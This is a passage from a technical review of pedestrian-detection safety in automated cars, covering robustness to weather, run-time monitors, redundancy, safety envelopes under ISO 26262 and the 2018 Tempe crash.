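| Pedestrians missed in clear weather | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Pedestrians missed in fog | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Difference between clear weather and fog | 4 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| Worst shortfall from the best possible | – | 3 points | 9 points |

Detector C misses more people than B in both clear weather and fog, so the worst-case rule correctly ranks B higher. But if both detectors were trained in clear weather, C looks ideal under the first definition because fog makes no difference to its performance.

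A safety factor that Varshney and Alemzadeh take from fairness research has a weakness similar to that of the first definition. It limits the risk for one group to, say, 5/4 of the risk for others, so a detector that misses 4% of adults may miss at most 5% of children. A developer could meet this limit by making the detector worse at finding adults.

Which detector the worst-case rule selects depends on the conditions in the set. Suppose we add darkness, where the best possible detector would miss 10% of pedestrians, B would miss 30% and C would miss 12%. B's worst shortfall is now 20 points and C's is still 9, so the rule selects C, although neither detector has changed. A small shortfall also doesn't guarantee a safety margin. B is close to the best possible detector in fog, but it would fail a safety requirement that allows only 5% of pedestrians to be missed.

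### What changes between training and use

In their later survey, Mohseni and colleagues distinguish several kinds of distribution shift. Let *x* be an image and *y* the correct answer:

- In a covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes, but the relation between image and answer, p(y|x), stays the same. Snow, low sun and a different season are examples.
- In a label distribution shift, the answers become more or less common, so p(y) changes while p(x|y) does not. This happens when a car trained on country roads drives through a town with many more pedestrians.
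- Out-of-distribution inputs share no content with the training data. Developers usually leave these to a monitor.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also studies spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but not in use. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images is on a crossing, the network may learn to rely on the stripes.

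Thick fog doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Once it hides a person completely, the image can be the same whether or not anyone is there, so no amount of training can enable a model to tell from the image whether a person is present.

None of these changes involves an attacker, so training against attacks prepares a network for a different set of images.

### How robustness training works

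Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, with the same labels as the originals. The alterations include rotating an image, changing its colours and erasing patches. AugMix blends several altered copies into one. Some methods also penalise the network when it gives different answers for two versions of the same image.

Domain randomisation varies the appearance of scenes at random, for example by giving simulated streets the style of unrelated photographs. The hope is that a model trained on these scenes will handle a real street as just one more variation.

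Developers can also train a network on several domains at once, so that it learns features that work in all of them. Mohseni and colleagues describe a 2019 example in which Wu and colleagues trained a detector for use on drones. They trained additional branches of the network to predict the weather, altitude and camera angle from the detector's internal features, while training the detector to learn features that made these predictions difficult. The resulting detector performed better than a standard one when these conditions varied.

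A pre-trained network learns first from a large general collection of images and then from a smaller set for its actual task. The features it learns from the large collection can make it less dependent on quirks in the smaller set.

Adversarial training uses deliberately harmful changes. For a network *f* with weights *w* and a loss function *L*, it solves

minimise over w: average of [(1 − λ) · L(f(x), y) + λ · max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

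Here δ is a change of at most ε to each pixel, and λ sets the weight given to the altered images. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the most harmful δ, and the network then learns to give the right answer despite that change. The search makes training much slower. Like the worst-case rule, the method is based on the worst member of a set, but this set contains only changes too small for a person to notice.

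### Clear-weather detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Early research relied heavily on ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark of ordinary photographs corrupted with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that networks trained on such corruptions can become too specialised in them. For driving, actual bad weather is a better test than artificial corruptions.

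Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them on real images from another data set. The table shows the average precision of YOLO11m, which had the highest clear-weather score:

| Condition | Test images | Pedestrian score | Loss for pedestrians | Loss averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people |
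|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3,563 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Fog | 490 | 0.57 | 10% | 0% |
| Snow | 496 | 0.58 | 10% | 24% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 0.49 | 24% | 24% |
| Night | 487 | 0.42 | 35% | 54% |

YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people on clear days and 36% at night. The average in the last column is less reliable because it gives all four classes equal weight, and the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. The two data sets differ in more than the weather, and without clear-day images from the second one, nobody can tell how much of each loss the weather caused. The average did not fall in fog, which is a reason for caution.

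Mahin and colleagues also calculate a robustness index, the average score in bad weather divided by the score in clear weather. Faster R-CNN, an older design, has the highest index, 0.80, compared with 0.75 for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m had the higher average score in all four bad conditions. Faster R-CNN lost less because its clear-weather score was lower, much like detector C.

Damaged sensor data can reduce performance more than bad weather does. According to *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), one camera-only detector's score fell to 3.3% under noise and 11.6% under blur, while two systems that combine different kinds of sensors lost less than 10% of their performance. A second sensor provides something like an engineering safety margin, as long as the two do not fail together. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six such systems and found that single-sensor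 failures made little difference, while combined failures had a significant effect. A high score on undamaged data was a poor predictor of how well a system performed under these failures.

### How much training recovers

*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) reports that in a 2025 robotics competition, better training procedures often helped more than small changes to a network's architecture. Nvidia's experiments with artificial weather, described in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), are among the more encouraging. The researchers used a video generator to turn recorded drives into rainy, snowy, foggy and night-time versions with the same road layout, then added these to 2,000 real clips to train a lane-detection network. In real rain, the network's score rose from 0.458 to 0.506, while simple pixel effects raised it only to 0.483.

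The benefit shrank as the amount of real data grew. In fog, the generated clips improved lane detection by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4% with 20,000. In rain, they raised the vehicle detection score from 0.176 to 0.203, but using ten times as many real clips instead raised it to 0.289.

Artificial fog did not help at all in a harder test. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained detectors on about 270,000 images from Waymo's public data, either as recorded or with fog added, and then tested them on 1,140 real foggy images from another region:

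| Training images | Score in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.065 |
| Artificial fog of one density | 0.063 |
| Artificial fog of five densities | 0.059 |

In 93% of 440 comparisons, people judged the artificial fog more realistic than fog from an established method, but this did not make it more useful to a detector. All three scores are very low, probably because the roads and cameras were also new to the detectors. Ren and colleagues had more success, possibly because they mixed generated clips with real ones from the same kind of vehicle as in their test.

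Training on real fog was far more useful. A detector trained on roughly 800 of the foggy images scored about 0.26 on others from the same collection. Training first on artificial fog raised the score by at most about 0.01, and only after Mohamed and Huang had increased the learning rate tenfold. At the usual rate, it lowered the score.

Labelling real images is expensive, so *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) uses a large image model, SAM3, to label them. SAM3 is too slow to use in a car, but its labels raised a faster detector's average score from 34% to 50% across 24 combinations of route, weather and light. *WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, 2026) similarly reports gains of up to 13% from combining simulation with filtered automatic labels for real bad weather.

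Some of the improvement that Gohari and colleagues found may have come from familiarity with the roads and cameras. Their training and test images came from the same drives and were sometimes perhaps only half a second apart. The largest gain was in direct sunlight. SAM3 itself scored 56% on average and 27% on an unlit highway. Gohari and colleagues consider even 56% insufficient for safety-critical driving and recommend adding radar or lidar.

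### Gains in one condition and losses in another

Training for the wrong condition can do harm. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained a small network to recognise traffic signs and tested it under five levels of rain. One of the methods they compared, from earlier work by Robey and colleagues, replaces the pixel change δ with a generator that adds realistic rain, and searches for the rain that confuses the network most. At the highest level, the results were:

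| Training | Signs recognised |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training with pixel changes | 54.0% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Most harmful generated rain, severe | 62.8% |
| Most harmful generated rain, mild | 70.2% |

The network performed worse with either adversarial training or AugMix than with no robustness training. AugMix may have done poorly partly because the experiment left out part of the original method. Training on mild generated rain prepared the network better for severe rain than training on severe generated rain did. For snow, training at the severe level generally worked better for severe conditions, so a developer could not have inferred the right training severity for one kind of weather from the other.

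*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) likewise notes that adversarial training can make a network less robust when its training data contain a spurious correlation. This is another reason not to treat resistance to attacks as evidence of safety in bad weather.

Jeon and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets and found that a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others. Simple augmentations, including AugMix, did best overall. But their images showed subjects such as simple shapes, faces, wildlife and tumours, and many of the shifts involved attributes such as colour or background, whereas severe rain hides part of the sign. The two studies are compatible if robustness carries over between related shifts, but a developer would still have to test whether rain and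 snow are related closely enough for a particular network.

Training a detector for bad weather can also reduce its accuracy in good weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that training a drone detector on fog reduced its clear-sky performance by 9.1%. It cites a study by Mai and colleagues in which fog lowered a detector's score by 42.67. Mixed training recovered 26.72 of that but lowered the clear-weather score by 8.23.

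If all three of those figures are points on the same scale, mixed training improves the average score only when more than about 24% of driving is in fog, and few cars encounter that much. Mixed training would still score better under the worst-case rule, which ignores how common fog is, but a statistical target for the whole vehicle would include the extra errors on every clear day. For a car that never drives in fog, mixed training would only add errors.

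### Turning a score into a reserve

A higher benchmark score is evidence that a detector has improved, but does not show how large its safety margin is. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers usually report average precision, which summarises performance over many confidence thresholds, while a car must use one. Real test sets are also small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images. By the 3/n rule, even a detector that made no mistakes on 101 independent images could still fail on up to 3% of similar ones.

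A deeper problem with the beam comparison is that fog, darkness and unusual clothing have no common unit for a detector, and extra robustness to one may be useless against another. One reserve of strength is enough for a beam because snow, furniture and people all load it with weight.

Developers can establish a margin for a single condition by measuring it. Suppose the operational design domain requires at least 150 metres of visibility, and tests in real fog show that the detector meets its pedestrian requirement down to 50 metres. The detector has a safety factor of 3 for fog. That factor does not cover fog at night, and Jeon and colleagues found that combined shifts are usually worse than single ones. The developers would have to repeat the tests for every combination the domain allows, or narrow the domain to exclude some combinations.

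Field data can show whether the domain's limits match conditions on the roads. If 30,000 representative drives never encounter visibility below 150 metres, the 3/n rule implies with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one drive in 10,000. A million cars that each make one drive a day could still have up to 100 such drives daily. The data also become less representative when the cars move to a new region or the season changes.

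Limits on use, such as a lower maximum speed, can provide a safety margin that covers several conditions at once. A car that needs about 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h, as in the earlier braking example, needs only 6 metres from 35 km/h. If the detector recognises a pedestrian 30 metres away, the margin is 6 metres at 70 km/h and 24 metres at 35 km/h. This margin helps whether fog, dark clothing or a dirty lens delays detection, but not if the network never detects the person.

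## Whether run-time monitors catch the errors that matter

When a detector misses a person, the car depends on a run-time monitor to catch the error. A monitor's value depends on how many dangerous errors it misses and how often it raises false alarms. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that rejects every image misses no errors but also rejects every image the detector handled correctly.

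### Why a confident mistake breaks no rule

The rules that monitors apply to ordinary software do not catch a missed pedestrian, because the detector returns an empty list on time and in the right format, just as it would on an empty road. A rule could identify the mistake only if the correct answer were available for comparison.

The network's own confidence looks like a way around this. A classifier gives each class *k* a raw score z_k, and the softmax function turns these scores into numbers that add up to 1:

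p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If a network's raw score is 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "post", its confidence in "pedestrian" is 88%. The confidence rises to 98% with a gap of 4 and 99.97% with a gap of 8. Mohseni and colleagues point out that networks with ReLUs can become arbitrarily confident about inputs far from their training data. Far enough from that data, the ReLUs stop switching on or off, so the raw scores change linearly and the gap between them usually keeps growing. An image unlike anything in the training set can therefore receive a higher confidence than a clear picture of a pedestrian.

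### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the observation itself, such as thick fog, and more training images cannot reduce it. Model (epistemic) uncertainty arises when the training data leave several different sets of weights equally plausible. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, give the example of a steering network trained only on motorways that receives an image of a dirt track. The network will output an angle, but its model uncertainty should be high. Training it on images of dirt tracks would reduce that uncertainty.

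Mohseni and colleagues (2020) link data uncertainty to unknown samples, but unknown samples fall under model uncertainty. The mistake could mislead a developer, because a monitor that measures only image noise would accept an unfamiliar scene if the image were sharp.

One way to estimate model uncertainty is to train an ensemble, several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. They tend to agree on familiar images, while on unfamiliar ones nothing in their training forces them to agree. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar variety from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and developers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different answer each time it processes the same image. After *T* passes with steering angles ŷ₁ to ŷ_T, the estimates are:

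mean = (1/T) · Σ ŷₜ

variance ≈ (1/T) · Σ ŷₜ² − mean² + a constant for noise in the data

For a classifier, the average alone can hide the source of the uncertainty. Suppose the average confidence in "pedestrian" is 50% in two cases:

| Confidence in each pass | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% in half the passes, 0% in the others | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

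Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. The difference in the last column is the mutual information, which is high when individual versions of the network make confident but conflicting predictions. We would expect the first row from an ambiguous image and the second from an unfamiliar one.

Michelmore and colleagues tested these measures on two steering networks in a driving simulator. In preliminary results, mutual information changed significantly up to five seconds before a crash. At the simulated car's speed of about 15 mph, five seconds of warning is about 33 metres of travel.

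This method requires extra computation. Mohseni and colleagues object that it needs 128 passes for each estimate, but Michelmore and colleagues chose that number to match their training batch size. An ordinary desktop computer kept up with the simulator's six images per second, which required 768 passes per second. A camera with 30 images per second would require 3,840. Fewer passes give a rougher estimate, though they may be enough. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used 64 passes in simulation and 16 on a small physical car, which processed about 20 images per second.

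### What temperature scaling can correct

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that it is right about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80%. Temperature scaling is arguably the simplest way to calibrate an overconfident network, according to the survey by Mohseni and colleagues. Developers divide every raw score by the same number *T* before applying the softmax:

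p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a number *T*, which developers choose using images held out of training. The network itself does not change. With *T* = 2, a gap of 4 between two scores gives a confidence of 88% instead of 98%. The survey reports that the technique also reduces overconfidence on images from a different distribution.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong answer, because the highest raw score remains the highest. With only two classes, it also doesn't change how images rank by confidence, so a monitor that rejects the lowest tenth will reject the same images as before.

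A single value of *T* also corrects only the average. Valentin illustrates how a model that is perfectly calibrated over all inputs can still be poorly calibrated for particular ones. Suppose a network assigns 90% confidence to every detection, half of them by day and half at night. If it is right about 98% of them by day and 82% at night, it is right 90% of the time overall, but at night it is wrong nearly twice as often as its confidence implies. Valentin's framework therefore includes a test of calibration within subgroups, which would expose this problem if night were one of the subgroups tested. If the detector misses a person and draws no box, no value of *T* can help, because there is no confidence to correct.

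### Rejecting doubtful answers

In selective prediction, a system uses an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold τ. For *n* predictions, two quantities describe the result:

coverage(τ) = accepted predictions / n

selective risk(τ) = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

Here are ten invented predictions, in order of confidence:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
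|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Different thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.96 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% |

Selective prediction works only to the extent that wrong answers have low confidence. A confidence threshold of 0.75 more than halves the risk and rejects one correct answer along with two wrong ones. A threshold of 0.96 rejects four more correct answers but keeps the confident mistake, so the risk is higher than with no threshold at all.

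*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses risk and coverage to connect a network's performance to automotive safety requirements. The networks it studies assign each pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or car. Risk is one minus the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, and coverage is the share of pixels the monitor accepts. To meet an example requirement of 95% overlap, the monitor had to reject pixels until coverage fell to 62%. No threshold achieved 98% overlap. These figures come from training images, so results on new images would probably be worse.

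Coverage also weights all pixels equally, even though rejecting a patch of road, which may contain a person, matters more than rejecting a patch of sky. A safety requirement would have to specify how much of the area in front of the car the monitor may reject, and for how long.

### Learning from the network's mistakes

Developers can also train a second model on the first model's mistakes. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) compared the manoeuvres of a camera-based driving model with those of human drivers and treated the differences as failures. They then trained a model to predict these failures from the scene. They conjectured that failures are more likely in heavy traffic, at complex junctions and in bad weather. If so, a monitor can learn to recognise difficult scenes without working out the correct manoeuvre.

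Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a "student" network to predict PilotNet's steering error from its saliency maps. The student learned from PilotNet's errors on a validation set, which is sensible because a network usually makes fewer and less typical mistakes on its own training images. The results were preliminary, and like all failure predictors, the student can learn only from kinds of failure that the developers have already recorded.

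### Recognising unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detectors do not need a record of failures. Some measure how far an image is from the training images, using the network's internal features instead of raw pixels. Others compress the image and try to reconstruct it. SMIRK's image check does this with a second network trained on normal scenes, so a poor reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar scene.

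Mohseni and colleagues added reject classes to the last layer of a classifier. The network first trains on labelled images of its normal classes, then on unlabelled images of other things, which it learns to assign to the reject classes. At run time, a single pass is enough both to classify an image and to reject it if it is an outlier, which takes much less computation than 128 passes. The researchers found that the reject classes also worked on kinds of outlier that were absent from training.

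All these methods depend on the quality of the network they monitor. Henriksson found that they generally separated familiar from unfamiliar images better as the network became more accurate. Once the network began to memorise its training data, the methods quickly got worse, until they could not distinguish normal images from random noise.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) doubled the brightness of a set of small photographs, and a network's accuracy on them fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would therefore reject many that the network had classified correctly, about four out of every five.

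The network also makes mistakes on familiar images. To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted all the others, on 54 combinations of networks and test sets. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed over 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images had changed in brightness or sharpness, or when an attacker had altered them. Better detection of unfamiliar images can't catch these remaining errors, because the simulated detector was already perfect.

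Guérin and colleagues used small images with one label each. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, studied missed people in larger everyday photographs and found an even wider gap. They measured how often a monitor ranked a photograph with a missed person as riskier than one without, where guessing gives 50%. Three monitors that flag unfamiliar images scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, while a failure predictor trained on examples of missed people scored 92.9%. The predictor compares the monitored detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose image network, and raises an alarm when they do not match.

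With a threshold that rejected about 5% of the photographs in which nobody was missed, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted photographs, compared with 64.3% in all the photographs. The comparison with the other three favours the predictor, since they had no examples of missed people to learn from. A simpler predictor that did have such examples reached 69.1%. The gain was also much smaller in unfamiliar conditions such as bad weather, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay from running DINO alongside the detector.

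Even a perfect predictor of errors would raise many alarms about errors that do not matter for safety. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates errors by their consequences, such as how hard a car would have to brake for an object it had missed. In two datasets of real drives, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error.

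A monitor's overall detection rate is hard to interpret because it counts critical and minor errors alike. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors, of which 200 are critical, meaning they could hurt someone. A monitor that catches 900 of the errors has a detection rate of 90%, but if the 100 it misses are all critical, it has caught only half of the critical ones. Developers would need to report the detection rate for critical errors separately, and most of the monitoring studies reviewed here do not.

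### 5,400 alarms an hour

A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 108,000 an hour. Even a monitor that accepts 95% of ordinary frames would reject 5,400 an hour, or three every two seconds. No car can react to every rejection, so developers filter the alarms over time, for instance by ignoring any run of fewer than five rejected frames. If the alarms were independent, a run of five would occur by chance about once every 30 hours.

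But alarms cluster because successive frames show almost the same scene. A low sun or an oddly shaped lorry that triggers one alarm is still in view a thirtieth of a second later. If the 5,400 frames rejected each hour come in runs of 30, the car gets 180 one-second alarms, and the five-frame filter removes none of them. A filter that waits for 31 rejected frames in a row would remove them all, but it would also delay every genuine alarm by a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres. During the five-frame filter's delay, the car travels only about 2.6 metres.

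A filter can also suppress genuine alarms. If a child is visible for half a second between two parked cars, a filter that requires an alarm to last a full second will suppress it. Misses also cluster. If the detector misses someone in 20 successive frames for the same reason, a monitor that accepts the first frame will probably accept the other 19.

### Recent results on road scenes

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for a network that detects objects in laser scans. The monitor tracks how the network's internal features change over the last four scans, which span 1.5 seconds. The study counted a frame as an error if the network missed a road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines features from several layers of two camera-based detectors. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tests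 a monitoring framework called FAME in a driving simulator.

| Monitor | Errors missed | False alarms | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, strict threshold | 5% of frames with an error | 75.9% of good frames | 0.159 ms, excluding the extraction of features |
| The same monitor, lenient threshold | 50% of frames with an error | 23.9% of good frames | The same |
| Keser and Knoll | 3.1–21% of frames with an error | Not reported | Under 1 ms |
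| Yang and Wang | 2 of 31 failed drives | 0 of 100 ordinary drives | Under 0.1% of the detector's processor time |

False alarms, rather than speed, are now the main obstacle for monitors of this kind, as the first row shows. Yatbaz and colleagues' test set had 6,019 frames, 918 of them with a missed object. At the strict threshold, the monitor flags about 870 of those 918 frames, but also about 3,870 with no missed object. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers the probability to under 4%, but the monitor raises no alarm in only about a fifth of frames.

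Using several scans helped a little. With a single scan, the false-alarm rate at the strict threshold was 81.8%. Yatbaz and colleagues also tried the detector's own confidence as a monitor, and it did worse than guessing. They think this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to get a high score. They present their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

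Keser and Knoll's results show how much a monitor's performance depends on the detector and the threshold. Their monitor missed 3.1% of the error frames for one detector on a large and varied data set, and 21% for another on a smaller one. In the second case, an older monitor missed only 6%, although it was worse at ranking frames by risk. Without the false-alarm rates, an engineer cannot tell which monitor would be more useful in a car. Some apparent false alarms were also due to mistakes in the labels, because the detector had correctly found a distant vehicle or a bicycle that the labels omitted.

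FAME's results look much better, but they cover a narrower problem. Engineers write the monitor's rules in temporal logic, and a program converts them into code. In the experiment, the rule was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres must keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. This rule catches flickering detections. In one simulated drive, glare from a low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking was no longer detected.

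Yang and Wang counted a drive as a failure if the detector's output broke this same rule. Detecting 29 of the 31 failures is therefore little evidence of how well the monitor catches other errors, such as when the network never detects a pedestrian. In both missed failures, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which a rule about confidence cannot catch. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against classifying a real pedestrian as a statue, but the monitor can check it only in a simulator, where it can look up whether the object is a real pedestrian.

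The absence of false alarms is encouraging but not conclusive. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per drive. If each drive lasted a minute, that would allow about two false alarms an hour.

### Diagnostic coverage

A safety mechanism under ISO 26262 detects a fault and keeps the car in a safe state or brings it to one. For hardware, diagnostic coverage describes how much of the problem the mechanism handles:

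diagnostic coverage = rate of failures detected or controlled / rate of all failures

Engineers can estimate both rates for a memory chip because they know how its cells fail and which faults an error-correcting code can repair. They don't have comparable knowledge about a pedestrian detector. Its failures depend on clothing, light and background, so the same monitor could have high coverage in one city and low coverage in another.

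Yang and Wang argue that a monitor like FAME can provide the coverage that ISO 26262 requires. They suggest splitting an ASIL D requirement between the network and a simpler monitor that meets, for example, ASIL B. ISO 26262 allows this split if the two parts are independent, but with a monitor at ASIL B, the network would still have to meet ASIL B too. The split therefore reduces the gaps in specification and verification but doesn't close them.

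Independence from the detector is even harder to show for a learned monitor. The monitors by Yatbaz and colleagues and by Keser and Knoll use the detector's own features, so if a person is not represented in them, both the detector and the monitor may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues' predictor is somewhat more independent because it uses DINO, which was trained on other images, but it still uses the same photograph as the detector. A learned monitor also needs its own safety evidence under ISO/PAS 8800.

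If an assessor asked for 99% coverage of critical misses, the monitor would have to catch all of about 300 independent misses to meet the 3/n rule, and 300 frames of the same overlooked pedestrian would count as one miss. FAME caught 29 of 31 failures, which is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 99%. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor could reach 99% only by rejecting more than nine out of ten good frames. Retraining the detector may also change which errors it makes, so the developers would have to measure the coverage again.

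The safety cage for a car battery described earlier avoids most of these problems because its monitor measures voltage and temperature directly. A car has no sensor that measures whether its camera has missed someone. The closest equivalent is a second sensor, such as a radar, which may report an object where the camera network reports nothing. Engineers can develop a simple rule under ISO 26262 to detect this disagreement, but the rule cannot identify which sensor is right.

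## What the vehicle does once an error is detected

When a radar indicates an obstacle but the camera network indicates an empty road, the car has to respond before anyone knows which is correct. It can slow down, brake to a stop, continue with fewer functions or hand control to a driver. Any of these responses can be wrong for the situation, and even a suitable one fails if it starts too late.

### Error handling in ISO 26262

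Mohseni and colleagues define safe fail as a monitor combined with a plan for graceful degradation, such as telling the driver to take over. ISO 26262 has a longer list. Salay and colleagues reproduce the four error-handling mechanisms in the 2011 edition:

| Mechanism | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
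| Graceful degradation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Independent parallel redundancy | – | – | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Correcting codes for data | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Two of these, correcting codes and static recovery, do little when a network misses a pedestrian. Correcting codes repair flipped bits. Static recovery returns the software to a known good state, for instance by repeating a calculation, which helps if a brief hardware error spoiled the first attempt. But a network that overlooks someone in fog will normally overlook them again when it processes the same image with the same weights.

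The remaining mechanisms are graceful degradation and redundancy, and how strongly the standard recommends them depends on whether the driver is attentive. The missed pedestrian in the earlier example is rated ASIL B with an attentive driver and ASIL D without one. The standard makes no recommendation for or against redundancy at ASIL B, but it highly recommends both mechanisms at ASIL D.

Graceful degradation could mean that a car stops changing lanes and halves its speed when its camera is dazzled by bright light. The lower speed makes it less harmful to detect a person late, but the car still has to detect them.

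### Two channels that miss the same person

A second detector can find pedestrians that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases.

Now suppose that a share β of each detector's misses has a cause that affects both, such as a dark coat at night. With *p* as the miss rate of each detector, a simple model gives:

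P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Pedestrians missed by both | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 2 times |

If two detectors have a tenth of their misses in common, these shared misses (0.1%) are about twelve times as frequent as cases where both miss independently (0.008%). A third detector with the same weakness would reduce the total only from 0.108% to 0.100%. The developers would gain more by finding out what the shared misses have in common.

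If the car brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian, it also brakes for both detectors' false alarms, so ghost braking becomes up to twice as common. If it brakes only when both detectors agree, ghost braking becomes rarer, but if the detectors miss pedestrians independently, the car overlooks 1.99% of them, nearly twice as many as with one detector.

Salay and colleagues wanted redundant detectors to differ in both model and training set, and different models alone may not be enough. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared image classifiers with a range of architectures and found them remarkably consistent in which pictures they got wrong. The pictures showed everyday objects rather than road scenes, so the result does not give a value of β for pedestrian detectors, but it is a reason not to assume that β is zero. By the 3/n rule, a team would need about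 30,000 independent encounters without a joint miss to confirm a joint miss rate of 0.01% directly.

Sensors of different types are more likely to fail independently, since fog that blocks a camera's view may barely affect a radar. But a person behind a parked van is hidden from both.

### Limits on what the network may command

Developers can also restrict the network to a set of behaviours known to be safe, which Salay and colleagues call a "safety envelope". Borg and colleagues likewise recommended safety cages after their review and workshops. A conventional program can enforce the limits.

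As an example, take a rule that the car must always be able to stop within the distance *d* that it can see to be clear. With a reaction time *t* and braking at *a*, the speed *v* must satisfy:

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a clear distance of 30 metres allows about 66 km/h, and 20 metres allows about 52 km/h. The program would prevent the path planner from exceeding these speeds.

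The rule depends on an accurate value for *d*. If *d* comes from the pedestrian network and the network has missed someone 20 metres ahead, the envelope permits a speed at which the car will hit them. A limit on the command itself, such as the lane-keeping assistant's cap on steering force, avoids this problem because it needs no knowledge of the scene, but it can't make the car brake for a person. To protect pedestrians, an envelope needs its own measurement of the road, which makes it a second channel subject to the arithmetic above.

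### Tempe, 2018: a response that came too late

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

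The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second at that point, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. At roughly 70 km/h, the times correspond to these distances:

| Time before impact | Event | Distance at 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | First detection | 109 metres |
| 1.2 seconds | System recognises the emergency | 23 metres |
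| 0.2 seconds | Waiting period ends; the operator gets a warning | 4 metres |

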